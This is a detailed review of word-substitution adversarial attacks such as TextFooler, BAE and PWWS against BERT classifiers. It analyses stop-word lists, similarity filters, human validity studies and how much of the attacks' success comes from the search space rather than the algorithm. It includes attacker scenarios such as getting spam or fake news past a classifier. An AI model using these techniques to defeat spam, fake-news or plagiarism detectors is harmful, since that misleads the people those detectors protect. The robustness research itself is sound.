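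If the filter increased the number of changed words, $n$, by 5%, a drop of about 4.8% in the errors per swap, $e$, would cancel out the effect. The filter raised $n$ only slightly, so extra swaps can explain the result only if the filter hardly reduced $e$.

That is plausible for a coarse filter, which still allows "face are" and wrong verb tenses. By removing other kinds of words, the filter may even increase the share of substitutes that are different forms of the original word, which are often ungrammatical. Zhan and colleagues may also have missed some of the filter's benefit because they counted errors with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that misses most wrong verb forms, according to Chiang and Lee.

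Zhan and colleagues leave the part-of-speech filter out of both their standard settings, including the one for attacks that are hard to notice. Most of the 11 attacks they reviewed did not have a separate filter of this kind either. The three that did were A2T, BAE and TextFooler. (The PSO attack checks part of speech too, but does so when it looks up words in HowNet.)

### What the stop-word lists contain

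All 11 attacks exclude stop words from replacement. According to Zhan and colleagues, TextFooler has its own list and the other ten use NLTK's. Jin and colleagues say that excluding stop words is important to avoid destroying the grammar. TextFooler drops them only after ranking every word, so the filter saves fewer queries than it could.

Stack Abuse's *Removing Stop Words from Strings in Python*, a programming tutorial, prints the lists from NLTK and spaCy, and TextAttack's code includes TextFooler's. The lists differ a good deal:

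| Words | NLTK (179 entries) | spaCy (326 entries) | TextFooler (266 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, no, nor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| never, none, nothing, nobody, neither, without | No | Yes | Yes |
| don't, isn't, wasn't | Yes | Only the ending "n't" | Yes |
| can't, as one word | No | No | No |
| I, you, he, she, it, we, they | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| us | No | Yes | No |
| mine | No | Yes | Yes |
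| be, have, had, do, will, very | Yes | Yes | No |
| show, serious, well, full | No | Yes | No |

Jin and colleagues describe their stop-word list as derived from those of NLTK and spaCy, but it lacks some words that are on both, such as "had" and "very", and includes "never", which is only on spaCy's. Because the list omits "had", TextFooler was able to change "we had perfect service" to "we assumed faultless services" in the Yelp review discussed earlier. Either library's list would have prevented it from replacing "had" with "assumed".

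Some stop-word entries protect words by accident. The NLTK and TextFooler lists include "won" because some programs split "won't" into "won" and "t". An attack using either list therefore cannot replace "won" in a sports story, where it may be one of the most informative words. If the program ignores capitalization, the entry "us" in spaCy's list also protects the country name "US".

A stop word can also get past the filter if it is capitalized. The lists are in lower case, which may be why PWWS could change "A company" to "amp company" even though "a" is on all three lists.

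The table shows how much the choice of list can affect the search space for this invented sentence: "We had never seen such a serious, very well acted film." The last column is calculated with the formula $(T+1)^W - 1$ from the first section, assuming three candidates for each open word and no other filters.

| List | Words the attack may replace | Possible changed texts |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | seen, acted, film | 63 |
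| NLTK | never, seen, serious, well, acted, film | 4,095 |
| TextFooler | had, seen, serious, very, well, acted, film | 16,383 |

TextFooler's stop-word list lets the attacker produce 260 times as many texts as spaCy's does. With spaCy's list, the attacker cannot replace "serious" or "well", which may be the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. A classifier could therefore look more robust only because the attacker chose spaCy's list.

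### Why it matters whether "not" is on the list

If an attack can replace "not", it can easily reverse a review's true label. Take the negative review "This is not a good film". If "not" is masked, a language model might propose "really", which gives "This is really a good film". A classifier that switches to positive is correct, but the attack would still count as a success. A part-of-speech filter would not necessarily prevent this substitution, because NLTK's tagger labels both "not" and "really" as adverbs.

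All three lists prevent this swap, but NLTK's omits some other negative words, such as "never". An attack that uses it could therefore change "I was never bored" to "I was often bored". BAE and BERT-Attack are particularly exposed because they use NLTK's list and take their candidates from a language model. Both also remove stop words from the model's proposals, but "often" is not on the list either, so they could make this change or its reverse. The separate antonym filters that these attacks use for sentiment tasks would catch such swaps only if they listed the two words as antonyms.

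A longer stop-word list would help, but none of the three includes "hardly", so an attack could still make the same kind of change to "I was hardly bored".

Attackers also need to be careful when they borrow a stop-word list from another program. Programmers usually use these lists to delete common words from a text before analysing it. Stack Abuse shows how to take "not" off the list so that the program keeps the word and can recognise negation. Taking "not" off an attack's list instead allows the attack to replace the word.

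### What happened when stop words were off limits

Zhan and colleagues compared attacks that had no stop-word rule with attacks that used the NLTK, spaCy or TextFooler list. Excluding stop words generally lowered the success rate. In most cases it also reduced perplexity, grammatical errors and the number of words changed. The worst results, from attacks on SST-2 with the search that tries every position, were very slightly negative.

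Both rules lower success, but only the stop-word rule reduces the number of changed words. A likely reason is that a part-of-speech filter removes some of the candidates for an important word, so the attack has to change other words as well. A stop-word list mostly removes words that matter less to the classifier, which an importance-ranked search would try last. Without the list, the attack can continue into these words and sometimes succeed after many swaps. The list makes those attacks fail, which lowers the success rate. It also lowers the average number of swaps if that average covers only successful attacks. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

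The choice of stop-word list made little difference. NLTK's list was slightly better than the others at improving the texts while preserving success, and Zhan and colleagues include it in their standard setting for attacks that are hard to notice. They use no stop-word list in their setting for attacks that succeed often.

The choice of list changed the invented sentence's search space by a factor of 260 because that sentence deliberately includes many words on which the lists disagree. In most texts, the words that matter most to the classifier are probably ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives that appear on none of the lists, which may explain why the difference between lists is small. The automatic measures would also miss some of the harm from a poor list. Changing "I was never bored" to "I was often bored" reverses the meaning, but it replaces only one word and leaves the sentence just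 as fluent and grammatical.

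## How much success remains when the meaning must be kept?

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until readers agreed, on average, that the changed texts kept their meaning. On five datasets, its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The exact figures depend on how people judge meaning and on filters that often let bad swaps through. Some attackers may only need a text to keep its true label, and far more changed texts do that than keep their meaning.

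### What the attackers' own raters found

Jin and colleagues reported high scores from human readers when they introduced TextFooler. They took 100 film-review sentences (MR) from attacks on an LSTM and 100 SNLI examples from attacks on BERT, and two native English speakers did each rating task. The labels the judges gave the original and changed texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated each changed sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar scores fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of five on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

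The SST-2 ratings that Zang and colleagues collected show more damage. With the attacks' usual settings, raters chose the true label for 65.5% to 74.5% of the successful attacks, compared with 90% of the original texts.

Some of those matches were lucky guesses, so the percentages are not the share of texts that kept their sentiment. Take the PSO attack on BERT, which scored 72%. Suppose a share $v$ of its texts kept their sentiment, and raters matched the label on 90% of these, as they did for the originals. If the other texts had no clear sentiment, raters would match half of them:

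$$0.9v + 0.5(1-v) = 0.72$$

This gives $v = 55\%$. If the attack had reversed the sentiment of the other texts, raters would match only about 10% of them, and $v$ would be 78%. The same score of 72% can therefore result from quite different amounts of damage.

### Similar, or the same in meaning?

Zang and colleagues asked about the label, and Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar, so neither group directly tested whether the meaning was kept. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

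Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues propose 4, "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. They did not also ask these raters Jin and colleagues' question, so part of the gap between the two results could come from the choice of raters and texts.

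The genetic attack's lower score is surprising because it replaces words only with very close neighbours. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's sentence check helped it. The number of swaps probably matters too. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, the genetic attack changed 14.7% of the words and TextFooler changed 5.1%.

One of TextFooler's successful attacks on MR badly distorted a review's meaning. The review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the attack changed "hardly" to "just". BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, with 99.8% confidence. TextFooler does not replace words on its stop-word list, but "hardly" is not on that list.

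Morris and colleagues also mixed original and changed MR sentences and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People thought a computer had altered 57% of the changed sentences and 19% of the originals. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### A stricter TextFooler

To improve the quality of the texts, Morris and colleagues first looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors, and set the minimum similarity at 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.

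The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder. TextFooler normally uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) instead, so its usual threshold of 0.878 is on a different scale. Morris and colleagues also used the grammar checker LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

They then removed each of the three filters in turn. The table gives success rates against BERT. MultiNLI is a dataset like SNLI that covers more kinds of writing.

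| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The original success rates for IMDB, Yelp and MR exactly match those implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so Morris and colleagues evidently took them from there. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on MR themselves, it succeeded 91.1% of the time, so the fall to 10.6% is slightly larger when measured from their own result.

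The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in success. Without it, success on IMDB was higher than the original attack's, although the sentence threshold and grammar checker were still running. The original requires a word similarity of at least 0.5, whereas this version had no minimum. A strict sentence check is therefore a weak safeguard on long reviews if the attacker can choose almost any neighbour.

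The average meaning score rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. People also found the changes harder to spot, guessing right 58.8% of the time.

The true share of MR reviews for which a meaning-preserving attack exists could be lower or higher than 10.6%. It could be lower because readers may have rejected some individual texts even though the average rating was about 4. It could be higher because a similarity threshold of 0.9 also rejects good swaps. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, because their own raters accepted many swaps with lower similarity. A better filter or a more thorough search might find valid attacks that the stricter TextFooler missed.

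### Can word similarity recognise a bad swap?

Chiang and Lee tested whether similarity between word vectors separates good replacements from bad ones. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, they collected synonyms that matched its sense in the sentence, along with several kinds of unsuitable words. They checked how well a minimum cosine similarity could keep the matching synonyms and reject each kind of unsuitable word.

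Chiang and Lee measure filter performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. At any threshold, precision is the share of kept words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that are kept. The area combines the results for all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

| Matched-sense synonyms against | Score |
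|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

So the filter removes antonyms and unrelated words well, but it is poor at distinguishing "commend" from "urge" as replacements for "recommend". The 0.627 may understate the filter's performance, because it depends on the same doubtful sense labels as Chiang and Lee's synonym counts.

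The score of 0.433 has a more awkward consequence. Other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are, so a stricter threshold removes the synonyms first. Here is how that could work for "recommend", with invented similarities:

| Candidate | Cosine | Minimum 0.5 | Minimum 0.7 | Minimum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommends | 0.95 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| recommended | 0.92 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
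| commend | 0.75 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| advocate | 0.72 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| urge | 0.60 | Kept | Removed | Removed |

At 0.9 the attack can still write "I highly recommends it", but it has lost its only correct synonym.

Much the same happened in the stricter TextFooler. Chiang and Lee counted the replacements in successful attacks on BERT with AG News:

| Type of replacement | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler |
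|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 399 (0.8%) | 53 (4.3%) |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 1,632 (3.3%) | 118 (9.6%) |
| Another form of the same word | 2,471 (5.0%) | 530 (43.2%) |
| Other | 45,008 (90.9%) | 526 (42.9%) |

The stricter attack made far fewer replacements of every type. "Other" words fell by 99%, which is an improvement, but matched-sense synonyms fell by 87% and word forms by only 79%, so word forms became the largest group. In one news item, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

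Chiang and Lee count such swaps as invalid because most of them are ungrammatical, but the swaps are still informative. Readers can understand "Recall Voted", and people learning English make similar mistakes. A classifier that assigns a story a different topic because of such a swap has a weakness, though a different one from mishandling synonyms.

### Why the grammar checker lets these through

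LanguageTool should have rejected "world oil marketed". To find out how often the tool misses such errors, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which it found no mistakes and put the verbs into wrong forms. For example, they changed "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" to "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". On average, they altered 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool found 0.97 errors.

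This also explains why removing the grammar checker from the stricter TextFooler raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The checker had little to reject once the word threshold was in place, and it missed many of the errors that remained. Morris and colleagues report that the stricter attack added no grammatical errors, but that count had to be zero because they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors.

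### What sentence encoders measure

Sentence encoders can also miss changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per AG News text, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured similarity with USE over a window of 15 words. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Other forms of the same word lowered it least. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

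Two small encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at recognising antonyms, but the one Chiang and Lee describe in detail still could not separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one. A larger encoder, with 420 million parameters, did no better than USE, so increasing the size did not solve the problem among the encoders they tried.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an attack on the filter itself, which replaces words with antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible. When such a text changes a classifier's prediction and passes the filter, the error may be in the filter rather than the classifier.

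Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the sentence-similarity score largely measures how many words have changed. The share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity across their text-classification experiments and 97% across their sentence-pair tasks. They took this as a sign that both numbers are good measures of how much a text has changed. It could equally mean that the similarity score adds little to a count of changed words.

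### Comparing with the original or the previous version

A sentence filter can still cut success sharply if it limits the total change from the original text. TextFooler's filter compares each new version only with the one before the latest swap, and Hauser and colleagues point out that this lets the text drift from the original in small steps. Chiang and Lee say TextFooler's filter compares with the original, but the algorithm published by Jin and colleagues matches Hauser and colleagues' description.

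A minimum cosine of 0.878 allows each swap to turn the sentence's vector by up to 28.6°. If two swaps turn it the same way, the similarity to the original can fall to

$$\cos(2 \times 28.6°) \approx 0.54$$

and after three it can be as low as 0.07. Real swaps are unlikely to line up so neatly, but the check does not rule it out.

Hauser and colleagues changed only this comparison, then tightened the thresholds. All the runs below were attacks on BERT, and the Yelp reviews each had fewer than 80 words.

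| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

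TextFooler's usual sentence check lowers the attack success rate by at most four points. Comparing the altered text with the original at the same threshold lowers it by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Reporting only "sentence similarity of at least 0.878" therefore omits the more important setting, which is the text used for comparison.

The two sentence filters that Zhan and colleagues tested, USE and BERTScore, lowered success, but the changed texts generally scored better on automatic measures. On MR and SST-2, however, some attacks with a USE threshold above 0.9 added more grammatical errors. Their setting for making attacks hard to notice requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and replaces the word vectors with HowNet. In that setting, TextFooler's success against BERT fell from 50.6% to 8.3% on AG News and from 71.8% to 28.7% on MR. Because the setting changes both the filter and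 the synonym source, these drops cannot be attributed to the sentence filter alone.

### How many attacks contain only good swaps?

Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 1% and 4% of successful attacks are valid. They based this estimate on people's ratings of single word swaps instead of whole texts. Raters saw 100 word pairs from each of four attacks, and another 100 with the surrounding words, and rated from one to seven how well each swap preserved the meaning.

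| Attack | Average for the words alone | Average in context | Swaps scoring above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when raters saw only the words, but much worse when they saw the context, as one would expect of synonyms for the wrong sense. BAE scored lowest, although its sentence threshold of 0.936 was the strictest of the four.

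Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If a share $q$ of all swaps are valid, and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks with $i$ swaps, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. The estimated average over all TextFooler attacks is about 4%. It is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

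The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, since readers will be less forgiving when several words change at once. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose 48% of swaps are valid in half the texts, because those texts contain words with good synonyms, and no swaps are valid in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but 11.5% of the two-swap attacks are now valid, twice as many as the formula gives. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but raters rejected most of the individual swaps from all four attacks, and that result doesn't depend on the independence assumption.

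Bad swaps may work partly because the classifier has rarely seen the new words. In the AG News training data, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times, its replacements 18 times, and BAE's replacements four times. When Hauser and colleagues retrained BERT on texts with randomly chosen neighbours swapped in, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. An attacker limited to good, common synonyms loses much of this advantage.

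### Keeping the label but not the meaning

The largest of these human studies gives a more favourable picture of some attacks, because participants judged labels as well as meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on classifiers of film and customer reviews. The participants labelled each text, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and compared other changed texts with their originals. The scale for meaning runs from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes").

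| Attack | Source | Readers chose the true label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic attack | Vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack | Vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | Vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
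| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO attack | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Unchanged texts | None | 88.8% | 21.4% | Not applicable |

Texts from the four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors kept their label almost as often as unchanged texts did. This fits the purpose of counter-fitting, which is to keep antonyms apart. Texts from BAE and CLARE kept their label at a rate close to chance, although readers found them suspicious less often than texts from most of the other attacks. The language models in BAE and CLARE evidently produced sentences that read naturally but often had the opposite meaning to the original.

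No attack scored close to "almost" for preserving meaning. A review can stay negative while its details change completely, so TextFooler can keep 85.9% of the labels and still score only 2.47 for meaning. This explains much of the difference between Jin and colleagues' favourable results and Hauser and colleagues' 4%.

The comparison of attacks isn't perfectly even, because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of texts at each level of change, up to 40% of the words, but two of the genetic attacks never change more than 20%. Changing more words made readers more suspicious and lowered the scores for meaning, but it did not affect how often readers chose the true label. The texts were also at most 50 words long.

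Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures seem to show that grammatical errors make readers suspicious, although the researchers conclude the opposite. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, and people suspected 44.6% of the texts for which the answer was "yes" and 73.0% of those for which it was "no". The researchers apparently took "yes" to mean that the text contains errors. The same mistake would explain why CLARE has the most texts with errors in one column of their results and the fewest with added errors in the next.

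### Must a change go unnoticed?

All these tests assume that a good attack leaves the meaning intact and arouses no suspicion. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. A spammer, for example, wants a message to get past the filter and still persuade somebody. The recipient never sees the original, so the new wording doesn't have to mean exactly the same thing.

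Morris and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone distributes an illegal copy of a document and alters the text to escape detection. Readers know the text was altered and don't mind, as long as they can still follow the content. But a student who hopes to fool a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many harmful texts must still influence human readers after passing the classifier. A phishing e-mail in strange English may put off its intended victims. They cite an attack on a fake-news detector that turned real names into "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo", which would hardly convince anyone the story was true. But they agree that the right test depends on the attacker's purpose, and that human judgement matters less when no person will read the text.

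An attacker can change a text's exact meaning and even make it less fluent, but must keep its true label. If a swap turns spam into a harmless message, the filter is right to let it through. For this kind of attacker, the share of texts that keep their label is a better guide than Hauser and colleagues' estimate, and for TextFooler that share is high. But the human studies here measured it on reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and spam or fake news could give different results. For example, when Jin and colleagues attacked fake-news classifiers with TextFooler, they could easily make real news look fake, but making fake news look real, as a propagandist would need to, was much harder.

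A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who has many texts to choose from. If the stricter TextFooler works on 10.6% of texts, and each text is an independent chance, the probability that it works on at least one of 20 is

$$1 - (1-0.106)^{20} \approx 89\%$$

The attacker could then read the successful versions and send only the convincing ones.

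## How much of a reported gain comes from the candidate set, not the attack algorithm?

The candidate set often accounts for most of a reported gain, and sometimes for more than all of it, meaning the new algorithm would have done worse than the old one on the same candidates. In experiments that changed the search space (the candidate sets and filters together) and the search algorithm separately, the search space usually had the larger effect on success. The algorithm matters too, especially when many candidates pass the filters or the attacker may change only a few words. Papers that introduce an attack often change both at once, so readers cannot tell where the improvement came from.

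### One attack, three success rates

Published success rates for TextFooler against BERT on AG News range from 51% to 87%. Jin and colleagues reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, a success rate of 86.7%. Yoo, Jang and colleagues ran the attack on the whole test set to build a public benchmark (*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, 2022), and Chiang and Lee report its success rate there as 81.39%. Zhan and colleagues got 50.63%.

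| | TextFooler paper | 2022 benchmark | 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86.7% | 81.39% | 50.63% |
| Texts | 1,000 | 7,600 | 500, averaged over two runs |
| BERT's accuracy before the attack | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.07% |
| Code | The developers' own | TextAttack | Not named |
| Neighbours per word | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum word similarity | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
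| Part-of-speech tagger | spaCy | NLTK by default | Not named |

Different denominators would explain little of the 31-point gap. The benchmark's 5,885 successes and 81.39% success rate imply about 7,231 attacked texts, which must be the ones BERT classified correctly. Dividing by all 7,600 texts would give 77.4%. Zhan and colleagues do not state their denominator, but even if they counted BERT's pre-attack errors as failed attacks, correcting for this would raise their figure only to about 53%. Chance cannot explain the gap either, because each experiment used at least 500 texts.

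The sentence filter is harder to compare. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler requires an angular similarity of at least 0.5 between two sentence vectors. Angular similarity is $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors in radians, but TextFooler's programmers forgot to divide by $\pi$. Their code therefore allows an angle of only 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. The same number can describe three quite different filters:

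| Meaning of "at least 0.5" | Widest angle | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \theta$, as in TextFooler's code | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| Cosine similarity | 60° | 0.5 |
| Angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$ | 90° | 0 |

Yoo, Jang and colleagues describe the limit as a cosine of 0.5, but they used TextAttack's version of the attack, which applies the narrower limit. Zhan and colleagues also list 0.5 and say they compare sentences by cosine. If they did use a cosine of 0.5, their filter was looser than the original, which should have raised the success rate.

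The settings they list therefore don't explain their low figure. The remaining possible causes are the copy of BERT, the tagger and the code. All three may have changed together, so nobody can use the published results to separate their effects. A different copy of BERT could matter even if it is equally accurate. When Morris and colleagues trained several copies of BERT on the same adversarial examples, robustness varied considerably with the random starting point and the number of training passes. Chiang and Lee note that papers on these attacks usually report results for one trained copy because the attacks take so long to run.

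A more robust copy of BERT probably doesn't explain the whole difference. PWWS also did worse in the 2024 comparison than in the benchmark, but only by 11 points (46.46%, down from 57.25%). TextFooler's lead over PWWS shrank from 24 points to four, so something specific to the TextFooler runs may also have differed.

### Swapping the algorithm and keeping the filters

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI and 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB. TextFooler has looser limits on word similarity as well as a different search algorithm. To separate the effects of these differences, Morris and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 MR sentences and gave both algorithms the same filters, first TextFooler's usual ones and then strict ones they had matched to human judgements of meaning.

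| Filters | Greedy search (TextFooler's) | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's usual filters | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Strict filters | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Changing the filters moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points with either algorithm, while changing the algorithm moved it by at most four. Contrary to the published comparison, genetic search succeeded slightly more often with both sets of filters, although it needed 42 times as many queries with the usual filters and 164 times as many with the strict ones.

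These four numbers make it possible to divide a gain into two parts. Let $s(a, F)$ be the success rate of algorithm $a$ in search space $F$. If a new attack uses $a_2$ and $F_2$, and an old one uses $a_1$ and $F_1$, the gain is

$$s(a_2,F_2)-s(a_1,F_1) = \big[s(a_2,F_2)-s(a_1,F_2)\big] + \big[s(a_1,F_2)-s(a_1,F_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the algorithm and the second is the effect of the search space. Suppose a paper presented greedy search with the usual filters as an improvement on genetic search with the strict ones. It would report a gain of 79.1 points, from 12.0% to 91.1%. But genetic search with the usual filters reaches 95.0%, so the search space contributes 95.0 − 12.0 = 83.0 points and the algorithm contributes 91.1 − 95.0 = −3.9. The change of filters would account for more than the whole gain, and the new algorithm would have made the attack slightly worse.

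Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's advantage over the genetic attack came from lenient filters. Their experiment supports this for MR, where greedy search had no advantage over genetic search. The experiment doesn't measure how much the filters contributed to the published gaps, because they didn't run the genetic attack's original filters or repeat the swap on SNLI and IMDB.

Yoo and colleagues describe a more extreme case from 2019. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues claimed that their sampling method beat the genetic attack, but they had applied none of the filters that the genetic attack uses to preserve meaning.

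### Two standard search spaces

Zhan and colleagues designed their two standard settings, one for unobtrusive attacks and one for high success rates, so that researchers can compare algorithms within a fixed search space.

| Setting | Unobtrusive changes | High success |
|---|---|---|
| Source | HowNet | RoBERTa |
| Most candidates per word | 20 | 20 |
| Sentence filter | BERTScore of at least 0.95 | None |
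| Word-similarity filter | None | None |
| Part-of-speech filter | None | None |
| Stop words | NLTK's list | None |

They then ran eight attacks against BERT, first with each attack's own search space and then with the two standard ones. These are the results on AG News for the seven attacks that only replace words:

| Attack | Search algorithm | Own search space | Unobtrusive | High success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
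| TextFooler | Greedy, by importance | 50.63% | 8.33% | 85.15% |
| BAE | Greedy, by importance | 17.87% | 9.66% | 81.62% |
| PWWS | Greedy, in its own order | 46.46% | 20.77% | 82.11% |
| Genetic attack | Genetic | 25.96% | 14.84% | 37.19% |
| Faster genetic attack | Genetic | 16.49% | 20.91% | 41.75% |
| Improved genetic attack | Genetic | 32.98% | 21.07% | 50.18% |
| PSO attack | Particle swarm | 56.84% | 25.61% | 94.04% |

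TextFooler and BAE show the effect of the search space most clearly, because their search algorithms are nearly the same. Nearly all of the apparent difference between them came from their search spaces. With their own candidates and filters, TextFooler was 33 points ahead. Its lead was under four points in the high-success space, and BAE was slightly ahead in the unobtrusive space. On MR, TextFooler led by 10.5 points with the original candidates and filters, but the two attacks were within about a point of each other in both standard spaces.

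Even when algorithms are compared in the same search space, their ranking can depend on which space is used. PWWS beat TextFooler by 12 points in the unobtrusive space and lost by three in the other. PWWS takes account of which words have damaging replacements, and this probably helps more when a strict filter removes most of the candidates. A paper that tests a new algorithm in only one space may therefore happen to choose a space that favors that algorithm.

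A more serious problem with the high-success space is that its settings don't prevent the attack from changing a text's true label. RoBERTa can generate "bad" as a substitute for "good", no filter would reject it, and without a stop-word list the attack may also replace "not". Some of the 85.15% may therefore be texts that BERT classified correctly after their true label changed. Zhan and colleagues judged the texts only by automatic measures, which would not reveal this. They recommend the space for testing robustness and for making extra training data, and both uses require the true label to stay the same.

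### When the algorithm matters

Zhan and colleagues argue that the search space has a much greater effect than the search algorithm. The contrast is partly due to the spaces they compared, one with a strict filter and one with almost no rules, and it also depends on the choice of algorithms. Yoo and colleagues tried ten search algorithms against BERT in each of three search spaces, and the table gives the lowest and highest success rates.

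| Dataset | Vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 29.9–47.2% | 53.7–74.9% | 72.3–96.6% |
| MR | 17.0–21.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 48.8–82.4% |
| SNLI | 18.3–20.1% | 46.2–52.6% | 68.4–89.4% |

On every dataset, the worst algorithm with WordNet or HowNet beat the best algorithm with the vectors, whose candidates were filtered most strictly. This strongly supports the claim about search spaces. But with HowNet on MR, the choice of algorithm alone changed the success rate by 34 percentage points.

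The choice of algorithm can matter most when working combinations of substitutions exist but are hard to find. With the vectors, success rates on MR differed by only five points across algorithms, probably because few successful texts remained for any of them to find. Success can also be so easy that most algorithms achieve it. In the high-success space on MR, six of the seven attacks in the previous table succeeded on more than 92% of the texts.

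*PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also compared algorithms in fixed search spaces. With BAE's candidates and filters, replacing the importance-ranked search with a beam search of width eight raised the success rate against DistilBERT on MR from 63.8% to 76.3%. It also raised the average number of queries from 58 to 642.

They suggest that importance ranking does worse because the ranking is unstable. When they removed the least important word from a text and ranked the remaining words again, on average 46% of the words in MR sentences and 72% of those in Yelp reviews changed rank. Their own algorithm, PARSE, groups words that are next to each other in the ranking and have unstable positions, then tries replacements for each group together.

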